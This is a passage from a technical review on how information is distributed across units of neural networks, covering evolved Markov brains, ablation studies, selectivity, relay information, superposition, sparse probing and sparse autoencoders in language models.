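| One detector, one irrelevant unit | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
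| Two copies | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

The exclusive-or code is the most distributed of the three, since neither unit is informative without the other, but it scores the same as a single detector. The score across units mainly measures overlap in the amount of information they carry, and is highest for copies. Ten copies of a perfect detector form 45 pairs and would score 45. The scores also rise with the total amount of information, so doubling every entry in the table would double smearedness without changing the pattern of the representation.

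This probably affects the comparison of architectures. One gate in a Markov brain can reproduce an exclusive-or, which a single weighted sum cannot do. Smearedness is therefore most likely to miss distributed information in Markov brains, which are the least distributed architecture by this measure. The finding that information about concepts is more concentrated in single units of Markov brains still holds for the information that single units carry.

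### Smearedness and noise

Hintze and colleagues then tested whether smeared representations are fragile. At each step, every sensor had a fixed probability of receiving a random value instead of the true one. They ran each perfect agent 20 times at each noise level and averaged the scores. Markov brains, which had the least smeared representations, were the most robust to noise, and recurrent networks, which had the most smeared, were the least robust. The researchers conclude that smeared representations make networks vulnerable to noise.

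The trend line behind this conclusion runs through only three points, one average for each architecture, and the architectures differ in much more than smearedness. In the recurrent networks and LSTMs, every sensor feeds into every hidden unit, so one false reading can disturb them all. A gate in a Markov brain reads at most four inputs. Dense wiring could therefore cause both the smearing and the sensitivity to noise. A fairer test would compare agents with the same architecture to see whether those with higher smearedness also lose more performance under noise.

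The noise also affected the sensors and not the hidden units, so the result is compatible with the evidence from dropout that redundancy protects a network against losing a unit. Hintze and colleagues add that they evolved their recurrent networks and LSTMs instead of training them by deep learning, so the comparison with deep networks remains to be made.

### Searching every set of units

Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) carried out the kind of search that Marstaller and colleagues had only described. In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, they evolved agents with eight memory units and computed how much information each of the 255 possible sets of these units jointly carries about each task variable. They define fragmentation as the size of the smallest set that carries a chosen share of the variable's entropy. If that share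 is 100%, a variable that one unit predicts perfectly has a fragmentation of 1.

In one task, Bohm and colleagues tested only memory. The agent received a random bit at each step and had to output the bits from one, three, five, seven and eight steps earlier. In 100 of 250 runs, Markov brains evolved to do this perfectly. The researchers describe four of these brains in detail. In two of them, a single unit predicted each output. In the third, one output had a fragmentation of 2, and each of the two units alone carried 0 bits about it. In the fourth, one output required three units.

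In the third brain, one unit of the pair holds the newer of two successive input bits, and the other holds the exclusive-or of the older and newer bits. Taking the exclusive-or of the two units always gives the older bit, although neither unit alone carries any information about it. For example, if the older bit is 1, the second unit holds 1 when the newer bit is 0, and 0 when the newer bit is 1. The exclusive-or of the two units is 1 in both cases. The whole-minus-sum difference is +1 bit, and the smearedness across the two units would be 0.

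This is direct evidence that evolved networks can represent a task variable purely synergistically, but it comes from a different task, so it does not confirm the claim about concepts in block catching. Bohm and colleagues report that this roundabout way of delaying a signal was not rare among their agents.

However, fragmentation above 1 does not prove synergy. Code (c), which represents the 16 classes as binary numbers, has a fragmentation of 4 although each unit contributes a separate bit. Checking for synergy also requires looking at the smaller sets, which Bohm and colleagues' tables make possible. The number of sets doubles with each additional unit, so the method is limited to small networks.

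Bohm and colleagues also studied robustness within each architecture. They drew an arrow to each unit from every unit or sensor that was, or might have been, needed to predict its next state, and used the number of arrows as a measure of complexity. In both Markov brains and recurrent networks, among agents that caught blocks perfectly, those with more arrows lost more performance when their genomes mutated. The recurrent networks all had the same number of genes, so having more genes to mutate cannot explain why the more complex ones were less robust. This result concerns the complexity of the network's computation, not how the network distributes any particular concept.

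### Memory outside the network

The block-catching agents in the same study faced a harder task, with blocks of three sizes. They had to catch middle-sized blocks only if the blocks were moving right. Even in agents with perfect scores, all eight memory units together often lacked complete information about the block's size or direction, including in the last quarter of its fall, when the agent had usually made its decision.

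Bohm and colleagues suggest two explanations. The agent may forget the block's properties once it has acted on them, or it may store them in its own position. In their simplest agent, a small block ended up over the blind spot, a right-moving, middle-sized block over one inner sensor, and all other blocks out of view. By then, a single memory unit controlled the agent's movements, and the sensors no longer influenced them. An observer who measured only the units would conclude that the agent had no information about the block's size, although it had sorted every block correctly.

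Beer and Williams (2015), in *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents*, analysed an evolved agent that meets two objects in succession. Beer's *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems* describes the agent's task as catching the second object if it is smaller than the first. Beer and Williams used information theory to follow how information about the objects passes through the agent and combines into a decision. Separately, they used dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, to explain the geometry and timing of that decision. Beer regards the two approaches as different views of the same system, not rival theories of cognition.

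The comparison task also shows a weakness of the whole-minus-sum difference. Suppose one unit stores the size of the first object and another the size of the second. If there are four sizes and the two objects always differ, each unit carries 0.54 bits about which object is smaller, because the smallest or largest size is enough to determine the answer. Together they carry 1 bit, so the difference is −0.08 bits. If the sizes instead vary evenly over a continuous range, each unit carries only 0.28 bits, and the difference is +0.44 bits. The experimenter's choice of objects therefore changes the sign of the difference, even though the units store the same two quantities in both cases.

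Beer reports that some evolved agents solve this task largely without the help of their bodies, while others depend on their bodies heavily. An agent that depends on its body could, for example, move to a different place after a large first object than after a small one, so that its position records the size until the second object arrives. An experimenter can test for this by measuring how much information the agent's position carries about the first object, as well as how much the units carry.

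## Whether informative units matter to the network's behaviour

An agent can use information that lies outside its network, as when its position records the size of a block, but a unit inside the network can also carry information that the network never uses. Suppose the small classifier has a ninth hidden unit that is on for animals and off for vehicles, but its connections to the output units all have a weight of zero. The unit carries 1 bit about kind (animal or vehicle), and a search for detectors would rank it first, but removing it would not change any of the network's answers. Mutual information measures how much an observer can learn about a variable from a unit, whether or not the network uses that information.

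To find out whether the network uses a unit's information, researchers have to intervene, usually by ablating the unit, which means fixing its output at a constant value, most often zero. They then run the test pictures again and record the loss of accuracy. If a unit's information reflects its role, removing the most informative units should reduce accuracy the most.

### Selectivity and damage

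Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three networks. A fully connected network classified handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network classified the CIFAR10 photographs, and a 50-layer one classified ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, meaning the outputs of one filter across the image. They scored each unit with a selectivity index borrowed from neuroscience:

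selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_other is its average activation over all other classes. The ideal cat unit scores 1, while the ideal animal unit scores only (1 − 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5, even though it carries more information about class.

Morcos and colleagues found that removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage was 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. When they repeated the analysis with mutual information in place of the selectivity index, it also predicted the damage poorly, apart from some relation in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR10 network. They suggested that highly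 selective units might even harm a network, and that explaining networks through such units "may be misleading".

They also studied batch normalisation, a training method that rescales each unit's activations over a small batch of inputs. It made networks more robust to the removal of units. It also lowered the units' selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class, so more units carried information about several classes.

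### Damage to single classes

When there are many classes, overall accuracy is too insensitive to show how much a detector matters. With 365 equally frequent classes, removing a unit that the network needs for only one of them can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore measured the damage to each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They removed units from two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

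Removing a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% for at least one class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar mixture, with some units important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

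The worst loss among 365 classes will usually be above zero by chance, since each class had only 200 test pictures. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new direction mixed many units, and removed these directions instead. The worst-hit classes lost less than they did when actual units were removed, so chance alone does not explain the damage.

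In AlexNet, removing a selective unit reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units did, but it caused a larger drop in the class whose accuracy fell most. Selectivity also helped predict which class that would be. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each unit's selectivity for every class in three copies of the network. In two other copies, it predicted the worst-affected class correctly for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

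These results explain why selectivity for one class need not predict overall damage, but not why mutual information also failed to predict it, since mutual information averages over classes just as overall accuracy does. The explanation is also weaker for the CIFAR10 network, where completely losing one of the ten classes would lower overall accuracy by up to ten points.

Zhou and colleagues then removed groups of units, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy for the class by 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random groups had a negligible effect. They call the chosen units the "most informative", but they selected them by the drop in accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy for a class can depend heavily on a few units, but it does not show that a measure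 of information would identify those units.

### Simpson's paradox across layers

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, offered a different explanation for the negative result. This is the published version of the study whose scores for single units appeared earlier. They trained five fully connected networks:

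| Data | Units in each hidden layer | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100, 100 | 50 |
| Clothing | 100, 100 | 50 |
| Clothing, small network | 20, 20 | 50 |
| CIFAR10 | 250, 500, 250, 500 | 35 |
| CIFAR10, narrowing network | 1,000, 750, 500, 250 | 35 |

Amjad and colleagues ranked the units by entropy, mutual information or Kullback-Leibler selectivity, again using one-bit (on or off) activations. They then removed more and more units from the bottom or top of the ranking, and compared the network's accuracy with its accuracy after removing the same number of units at random. Each run started from different random weights.

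Ranking the units in both layers of the digit network together made the scores seem useless or even misleading. In networks trained with dropout, removing the 101 units with the lowest entropy left accuracy 51.2 points lower than random removal did. Removing the units with the least mutual information was also worse than random removal.

Amjad and colleagues attributed this to the higher information per unit in the second layer, which left almost only first-layer units at the bottom of the ranking. The second layer depends on the general features those units detect, whereas the network can lose many of the second layer's more repetitive units.

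Within the first layer, ranking units by mutual information distinguished the ones that mattered more to accuracy. Compared with removing 80 of the layer's 100 units at random, removing the 80 least informative left accuracy 21.9 points higher, and removing the 80 most informative left it 47.4 points lower.

A relation that holds within groups but reverses when the groups are combined is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Four invented units show how it can arise:

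| Unit | Layer | Mutual information (bits) | Accuracy lost without it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0.7 | 3 |

In each layer, the more informative unit matters more to the network's behaviour. Across all four units, however, the rank correlation between information and loss is −0.6, because the second layer's units have higher information but smaller losses.

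Simpson's paradox cannot be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also examined each layer separately. In their CIFAR10 network, the negative correlation between selectivity and damage came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relation. Batch normalisation might account for some of the remaining disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used it by default in their convolutional networks, and the rankings of Amjad and colleagues worked poorly in networks trained with both batch normalisation and dropout. In the first layer of a digit network trained this way, removing the 80 units with the lowest Kullback-Leibler selectivity was no better than removing 80 at random.

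The positive relation is therefore best supported for fully connected networks of rectified linear units without batch normalisation, though there were exceptions even among these. In the small clothing network trained with dropout, removing the first-layer units with low Kullback-Leibler selectivity did more harm than removing units at random. Amjad and colleagues suggest that a layer of only 20 units is too small for specialised units and needs units that help with several classes. Results for sigmoid units were inconclusive.

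### Removing one unit or many

Single and cumulative ablation can give different results because of redundancy and synergy. The table shows how many bits of information about the task variable the network loses when one or both units of a pair are removed, if no other units carry that information.

| Pair | Task variable | Information in each unit | Lost without one unit | Lost without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
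| Two identical animal units | Kind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Animal and small units | Class | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Small and mixed units | Kind | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating units one at a time misses important units that are redundant, such as the identical units, while ranking units by mutual information misses important units that act synergistically, such as the small and mixed units.

For a pair of units, the loss from removing both, minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone, equals the whole-minus-sum difference with its sign reversed. The result is 1 bit for the identical units, 0 for the animal and small units, and −1 bit for the small and mixed units. A joint loss larger than the sum of the single losses is therefore a sign of redundancy. According to Amjad and colleagues, removing pairs of units from a digit network often had this effect in the 2019 ablation study.

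Ablating a single unit therefore tests whether the network needs that unit when all the others are intact, not how much information the unit carries. This is consistent with Gutknecht and colleagues' 2025 finding that a unit's contribution to vulnerability is linked to the damage caused by removing it.

Cumulative ablation can reveal redundancy across a whole layer. In the fourth hidden layer of Amjad and colleagues' first CIFAR10 network, the network lost its ability to classify only after roughly the 250 most informative of the 500 units were removed, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. In the third layer, by contrast, about 70 of its 250 units were active. Removing these 70 made classification impossible, while removing all the others had almost no effect.

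Removing larger groups of units can also reveal a weakness that doesn't appear when smaller groups are removed. Morcos and colleagues used dropout to train networks to classify digits with randomly assigned labels, which the networks could only memorise. These networks lost almost no training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, their accuracy fell much faster than that of networks trained on the true labels. This fits Morcos and colleagues' reasoning that a memorising network needs only enough copies of each piece of information to survive dropout.

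Cumulative ablation provides weaker evidence of synergy. In the first layer of the CIFAR10 networks trained without dropout, removing units in order of mutual information, starting from either the highest or the lowest, reduced accuracy more than removing them at random. Accuracy declined almost linearly. Amjad and colleagues suggest that class information in this layer may require many units together.

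But the one-bit scores can also miss information that a single unit carries on its own, without synergy. In the second layer of the narrowing network, more than half of the units had zero entropy, yet removing them lowered accuracy. These units must have been on for every picture, but the strength of their responses varied in useful ways. The scores miss this variation because they put all "on" responses in the same bin.

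### Unfamiliar activity

Removing a unit can lower a network's accuracy even when no information is lost. Suppose an output unit adds the activations of the two identical animal units, each 0 or 1, and outputs "animal" when the sum exceeds 0.5. Removing one copy does not change the output. If the threshold is 1.5 instead, the sum can no longer exceed it, and the network classifies every picture as a vehicle. The remaining copy still carries the full bit, but the output unit cannot use it without a new threshold or weight.

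The main objection to ablation is that it can put a network into states it never encountered in training. The damage then reflects both the missing information and the effect of the unusual activity on the network. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that fixing a unit at a value far outside its normal range would probably do drastic damage.

Fixing a unit at zero removes the same information as fixing it at its average, because a constant carries none. Amjad and colleagues point out in the earlier version of their study that the choice of constant only shifts the inputs to the next layer. Any difference in accuracy between the two methods must therefore come from how the rest of the network responds to that shift.

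The damage done by fixing a unit's output can depend on the value chosen. In Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR10 networks, fixing units at their averages did more damage than fixing them at zero. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this consistently. Fixing units at zero did less damage in rectified linear networks trained with dropout on digits or clothing, perhaps because dropout had already exposed the networks to units that output zero. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, fixing units at their averages sometimes did less damage.

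The shift can make a nearly uninformative unit look important. A unit that is on for 99% of pictures has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but setting it to zero changes the next layer's input for almost every picture. Removing groups of units makes the problem worse, since a network has probably never processed a picture with 80 of its 100 units silent. Comparing an ordered removal with a random removal of the same size controls for some of the shift, but not for differences in how active the chosen units are. Retraining the next layer's weights after each removal would be a stricter test of whether the remaining units still carry the information.

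### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation has another limit, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, set out to overcome. Removing a selective unit from a trained network shows what happens to a network that developed with that unit. It does not show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added the selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises:

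loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity of the units)

The classification error is the usual cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. The average covers the convolutional layers but not the output layer, which has to be selective to name a class. They trained each convolutional network 20 times at every setting.

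In ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, discouraging selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2%. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10, reducing average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20, to near zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Encouraging selectivity, even by a small amount, lowered accuracy in every network.

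The penalty on selectivity could have moved it from single units to linear combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective combinations, and found that these had become less selective too. They conclude that class selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

This is better evidence than ablation that networks can work without class detectors, but it does not apply directly to mutual information. With ten classes, a perfect detector has a selectivity index of 1 and carries 0.47 bits about class. A splitter, which is on for five classes, has an index of 0.38 and carries 1 bit. Replacing every detector with a splitter would therefore divide selectivity by 2.6 but more than double the information per unit. The near-zero result is stronger evidence, because a unit with an index close to zero has almost the same average activation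 for every class.

The experiment also does not cover selectivity for features other than classes, such as beds or the orientation of an edge. Leavitt and Morcos describe a study in which removing units that were highly selective for orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

### Relay information

All the scores so far compare a unit with the true label and ignore the network's answer. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure that includes both. Let Y be the true label, Ŷ the network's answer, X_R the set of hidden units under study and X₀ all the other hidden units. The relay information of the set is the information that label, answer and set have in common once the other units are known:

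I_R = I(Y;Ŷ;X_R|X₀)

In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden units together determine the answer. If the measurement preserves their full activations, the formula therefore simplifies to

I_R = I(Y;Ŷ|X₀)

A unit's relay information is the part of the agreement between label and answer that the other units cannot account for. Suppose a network answers "animal" or "vehicle" by copying the ideal animal unit, and does not use the noisy animal unit, which carries 0.296 bits about kind. The noisy unit then has 0 bits of relay information, and the ideal unit has 0.704 bits, which is the uncertainty about kind that remains once the noisy unit's value is known.

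Relay information still depends only on how often labels, activations and answers occur together. If the network uses only one of two identical animal units, both have a relay information of 0. Only an intervention can show which one it uses, because removing that unit may ruin the answers, while removing the other changes nothing.

To find the units that relay information about a given digit, Hintze and Adami start with the whole hidden layer. They test the effect of removing each unit, then remove the one whose loss leaves the most relay information, and repeat until one unit remains. For 20 units, this takes 210 evaluations, compared with 1,048,575 for all possible sets. On their computer, this method reduced the time from about 24 hours to 30 seconds.

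Redundancy can distort the results of this greedy procedure. If three units together hold some information and two others hold it as well, removing any one of the five loses none of it, so which group remains depends on an arbitrary choice.

Hintze and Adami also describe sets of units that lose all their information when any one unit is removed, and call that information encrypted. The small and mixed units form such a set for information about kind. Removing the small unit loses 1 bit, and removing the mixed unit afterwards appears to lose nothing. To avoid undervaluing the units removed last, Hintze and Adami credit each unit with all the losses up to and including its own removal, which gives both units 1 bit.

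This account fits the joint information in the remaining units, but not the formula for relay information. The formula treats removed units as known. Because the mixed unit and the small one together identify kind, the mixed unit would still have 1 bit after the small one is removed.

Their proof that greedy removal works in the absence of redundancy also uses joint information, but it establishes less than they claim. It shows that removing several units loses at least as much information as removing the single unit whose removal loses the least. This does not guarantee that the procedure finds the best set of every size. Suppose units 1 and 2 jointly hold 1 bit as an exclusive-or, while units 3 and 4 each hold a separate 0.6 bits. The procedure removes units 3 and 4 first and keeps units 1 and 2, which carry 1 bit, although units 3 and 4 together carry 1.2 bits.

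Hintze and Adami tested the method on a network in which they already knew which units relayed information about each digit. They trained ten small networks, each with two hidden units, to recognise one digit each, then joined them without further training into a network with 20 hidden units. The method correctly identified the pair of units for each digit. In an ordinary network with 20 hidden units, which learned all ten digits together, the information was spread over many units without clear modules. Many units relayed information about a digit without being essential to recognising it, probably because other units carried the same information.

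They also computed the information carried by every possible set in the ordinary network, and report that fewer than 0.9% carried more than the sets found by greedy removal. This check is weaker than it sounds, because 0.9% of all sets is more than 9,000.

Finally, they set groups of units to zero and compared the damage with the groups' relay information. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the joined network and at least 45% in the ordinary one, and it predicted the damage much better than group size did. So relay information identifies groups that affect the network's answers, although less reliably when many units contribute to each answer.

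The estimates also need another check. Twenty on/off units have over a million possible states, but there were only 60,000 training pictures. Hintze and Adami argue that this was enough because the measured entropy of the hidden layer was only about 3.32 bits, which is what ten equally common patterns would give. The digits have the same entropy, so almost every handwritten 7, for example, would have to produce the same pattern in all 20 units. This is surprising because handwriting varies widely. Counting the distinct patterns would show whether it is true.

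## How the choice of unit changes the answer in large models

All the measurements so far start from a given set of units. In a language model, the possible units include single neurons, whole attention heads, and features that a second network extracts from the activations. The same variable can look specialised in one set of units and distributed in another, even when the network's activity is identical.

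### Rotating two units

Suppose A and B are independent features of the input, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Unit 1 outputs A and unit 2 outputs B, so unit 1 carries 1 bit about A and unit 2 carries 0 bits about A.

Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes the units output (A+B)/√2 and (A−B)/√2. The first unit outputs √2 when both features are +1, −√2 when both are −1, and 0 when they differ. A nonzero output identifies A, but an output of 0, which occurs half the time, gives no information about A, so the unit carries 0.5 bits about it. The second unit is nonzero exactly when the features differ, and it also carries 0.5 bits about A. One of the two units is nonzero for every input, so together they still carry 1 bit.

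An invertible change of coordinates does not change the information that the activations jointly carry about Y. If Z is an invertible function of the activations X, then X and Z determine each other, so the data processing inequality gives I(X;Y) ≥ I(Z;Y) ≥ I(X;Y), and therefore I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y). This argument does not apply to single units, because each new unit can mix several old ones.

The whole-minus-sum difference is zero both before and after the 45-degree rotation, although the detector for A has disappeared. Other invertible changes do alter it:

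| Outputs of the two units | Information about A in unit 1 | In unit 2 | Joint information | Difference D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated by 10 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A × B and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

After a rotation by 10 degrees, each unit has a different value for each of the four combinations of A and B, so each identifies A exactly, even though unit 2 varies mostly with B. Splitting the outputs at zero would remove all of unit 2's information about A and bring the difference back to zero. In the last row, the product shows only whether A and B match, which gives no information about A unless B is known. The same activity can therefore give a deficit, a zero or a surplus. Partial information decomposition does not remove this ambiguity, because under the minimum rule the bit is unique to unit 1 in the first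 row but half redundant and half synergistic in the second.

### Coordinates that matter to the network

Rotating a layer's activations need not change what the network computes if the next layer only multiplies them by weights, because new weights can undo the rotation. If the network first applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, new weights generally cannot undo the rotation, because the function acts on different sums. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore reserves the word "neuron" for activations immediately after such a function, and says that these activations have a privileged basis.

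Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a residual stream. This is a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds its output to it. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so Gurnee and colleagues would expect a rotated version to work equally well, apart from quirks of the training algorithm. The TabPFN search scored individual entries of what appear to be residual stream vectors. Different entries could have scored highest in an equivalent model with rotated vectors.

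A privileged basis does not guarantee that features line up with neurons, so Gurnee and colleagues tested for alignment in early layers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They multiplied the activations by random matrices to form random combinations of neurons, then compared the 50 best combinations with the 50 best single neurons at recognising two-word phrases. The single neurons did better, so the neuron coordinates have some meaning in those layers.

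### More features than neurons

Language has far more features than a model has neurons. GPT-3 has roughly 5 million neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that it probably has information about more people than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses small networks to study superposition, which is how a model can store more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap, so neurons respond to several unrelated things.

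Gurnee and colleagues describe how to store any number of mutually exclusive features in two dimensions. For five features, five points are spaced equally around a circle, and each feature sets the two activations to the coordinates of its point. To read a feature, the network multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's point, adds the products and a negative bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. With a squared radius of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, the present feature gives 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, give 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0. The other two give negative results, which become zero.

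The five features can then be read without error, but neither dimension is a detector. If the first point lies on the horizontal axis, for example, the second and fifth features produce the same horizontal activation.

The scheme fails when features occur together. If the first and third features are both present and their activations sum, the reading is 0 for both and 0.447 for the second feature, which is absent. Such errors are infrequent when features are rare, since two independent features that each occur in 1% of inputs occur together in only 0.01%. Two-word phrases never occur together, because only one can end at a given token.

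A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can also be polysemantic without it. The rotated pair, for example, has two polysemantic units but only two features. To establish superposition, one has to find more features than neurons.

### Sparse probing

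Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that represent any of more than 100 features, such as the language of a text or a person's occupation. They trained sparse probes, like those in the TabPFN study, and compared several ways of choosing the neurons, including mutual information.

Each probe's F1 score combines its rates of missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Probes using one neuron had an average F1 of 0.831 when the neuron was chosen by mutual information, and 0.832 when it was chosen by the difference in average activation between inputs with and without the feature. A random neuron scored 0.573. With eight neurons, selection by mutual information reached 0.886, while two methods that fitted many neurons at once reached 0.902 and 0.906. This gap could arise because the eight neurons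 with the highest individual scores may carry much of the same information.

Gurnee and colleagues tested mutual information only on the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest difference in average activation, so the test may have excluded neurons that carried information in other ways.

For 21 two-word phrases, "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports many single neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the phrase from others that shared one of its words. But in a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the sample.

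The information in a neuron depends on the inputs used to measure it. Suppose a neuron is on for every occurrence of "social security" and for 1% of all other tokens. It would look like a perfect detector on a test set that happened to contain none of that 1%. If the phrase ends at one token in 10,000 of ordinary text, only about 1% of the tokens that turn the neuron on are occurrences of the phrase, and the neuron provides 45% of the information needed to identify it.

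Other neurons seemed to have a single role. Some were active almost only in French text, others in Go code or patent documents. Setting one French neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has 12,288 neurons, raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, with 524,288 neurons, the increase was 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. The French neuron, for instance, also responded to French names in other languages.

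A probe that needs several neurons is also weak evidence of superposition. A model might have one specialised neuron for each kind of athlete, and a probe for "athlete" would then need all of them. For some properties, no small group of neurons was enough. Probes for false statements kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where they reached 90% accuracy, and the researchers suspected that even these probes were detecting unexpected text rather than falsehood.

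### Recent scores for neurons

More recent searches often use measures related to mutual information. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) selects language-specific neurons by the entropy of their activation rates across languages. The method divides a neuron's rate for each language by the sum of its rates for all languages, then computes the entropy of the result. An entropy of zero means the neuron is active in only one language.

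This score does not depend on how often a neuron is active. With ten equally frequent languages, a neuron that is active on 1% of French tokens and no others has the best possible entropy, but it carries only 0.003 bits of information about the language. The study therefore also excludes neurons with weak activity.

*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) uses mutual information differently, to measure how well a concept's representation in one language predicts its representation in another. During training, this mutual information changed in much the same way as the correlation between the representations. In the trained model, any two languages shared about a sixth of the 500 neurons most selective for a concept. The mutual information shows that representations are alike across languages, but it does not measure how specialised any neuron is.

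Even a neuron with a perfect score may not determine the model's output by itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists several neurons whose values perfectly separate prompts that require an Arabic answer from all others, so on those prompts each neuron's value carries all the information about whether the answer should be in Arabic. But the study found no single neuron that controls the output language by itself.

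### Features from sparse autoencoders

If neurons are polysemantic, researchers can look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a layer's activations x into a longer list of values z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from z. One version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty on activity. Each zⱼ is a learned feature. *Position* (2025) gives the reason for the penalty: a large body of text covers many concepts, but a single sentence contains very few.

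Mutual information can help label these features. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* that earlier methods favour frequent linguistic patterns over meaning. Their alternative selects the words that share the most mutual information with a feature, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

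Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, compares whole sets of features. The method records how often each feature is active in generated text and in a target set, such as questions, and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This divergence is also a mutual information, because if a coin toss decides which distribution a feature is drawn from, the divergence equals the information the feature carries about the toss. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no features in common. Morise uses the divergence to construct vectors that shift the model's activations towards the target. A high divergence means that the two kinds of text activate different features, but it could come from a single detector or from small differences in thousands of features.

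### Found or constructed?

All the learned features together cannot carry more information than the layer they come from, but a single feature can carry more than any single neuron. In the rotated pair, each unit carries only half a bit, but a feature equal to the sum of the two activations divided by √2 equals A and so carries the full 1 bit. High information in a learned feature therefore shows that a weighted sum can extract the variable, not that the network had a specialised unit for it.

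Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different features, which suggests that they don't simply discover units that were already there. In one case reported by Paulo and Belrose (2026) in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, autoencoders with about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them.

The size of the autoencoder also matters. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that smaller autoencoders miss features that larger ones contain. They also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The same activity in the language model can therefore be described as one specialised unit for Einstein or as a combination of three units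 that each apply to other people too.

Labels can make learned features match human concepts more closely, but only by building those concepts into the training. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defined concepts in advance, such as "the subject is an actor", and trained some autoencoders to align their features with these concepts. As expected, their features matched the concepts better than those of ordinary autoencoders.

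A feature's usefulness has to be tested separately from how clear its meaning is. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and found only a weak relation between how interpretable the features were and how well they steered the models' output.

A learned feature is best regarded as a constructed unit that may correspond to something real. The feature's direction exists in the activations, and changing them along that direction can affect the output. But the autoencoder's size, starting weights and training partly determine how it divides the activity into features. Anyone claiming that a model has a specialised feature for a concept therefore needs to show that the feature reappears in other autoencoders.

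### A synergistic core of attention heads

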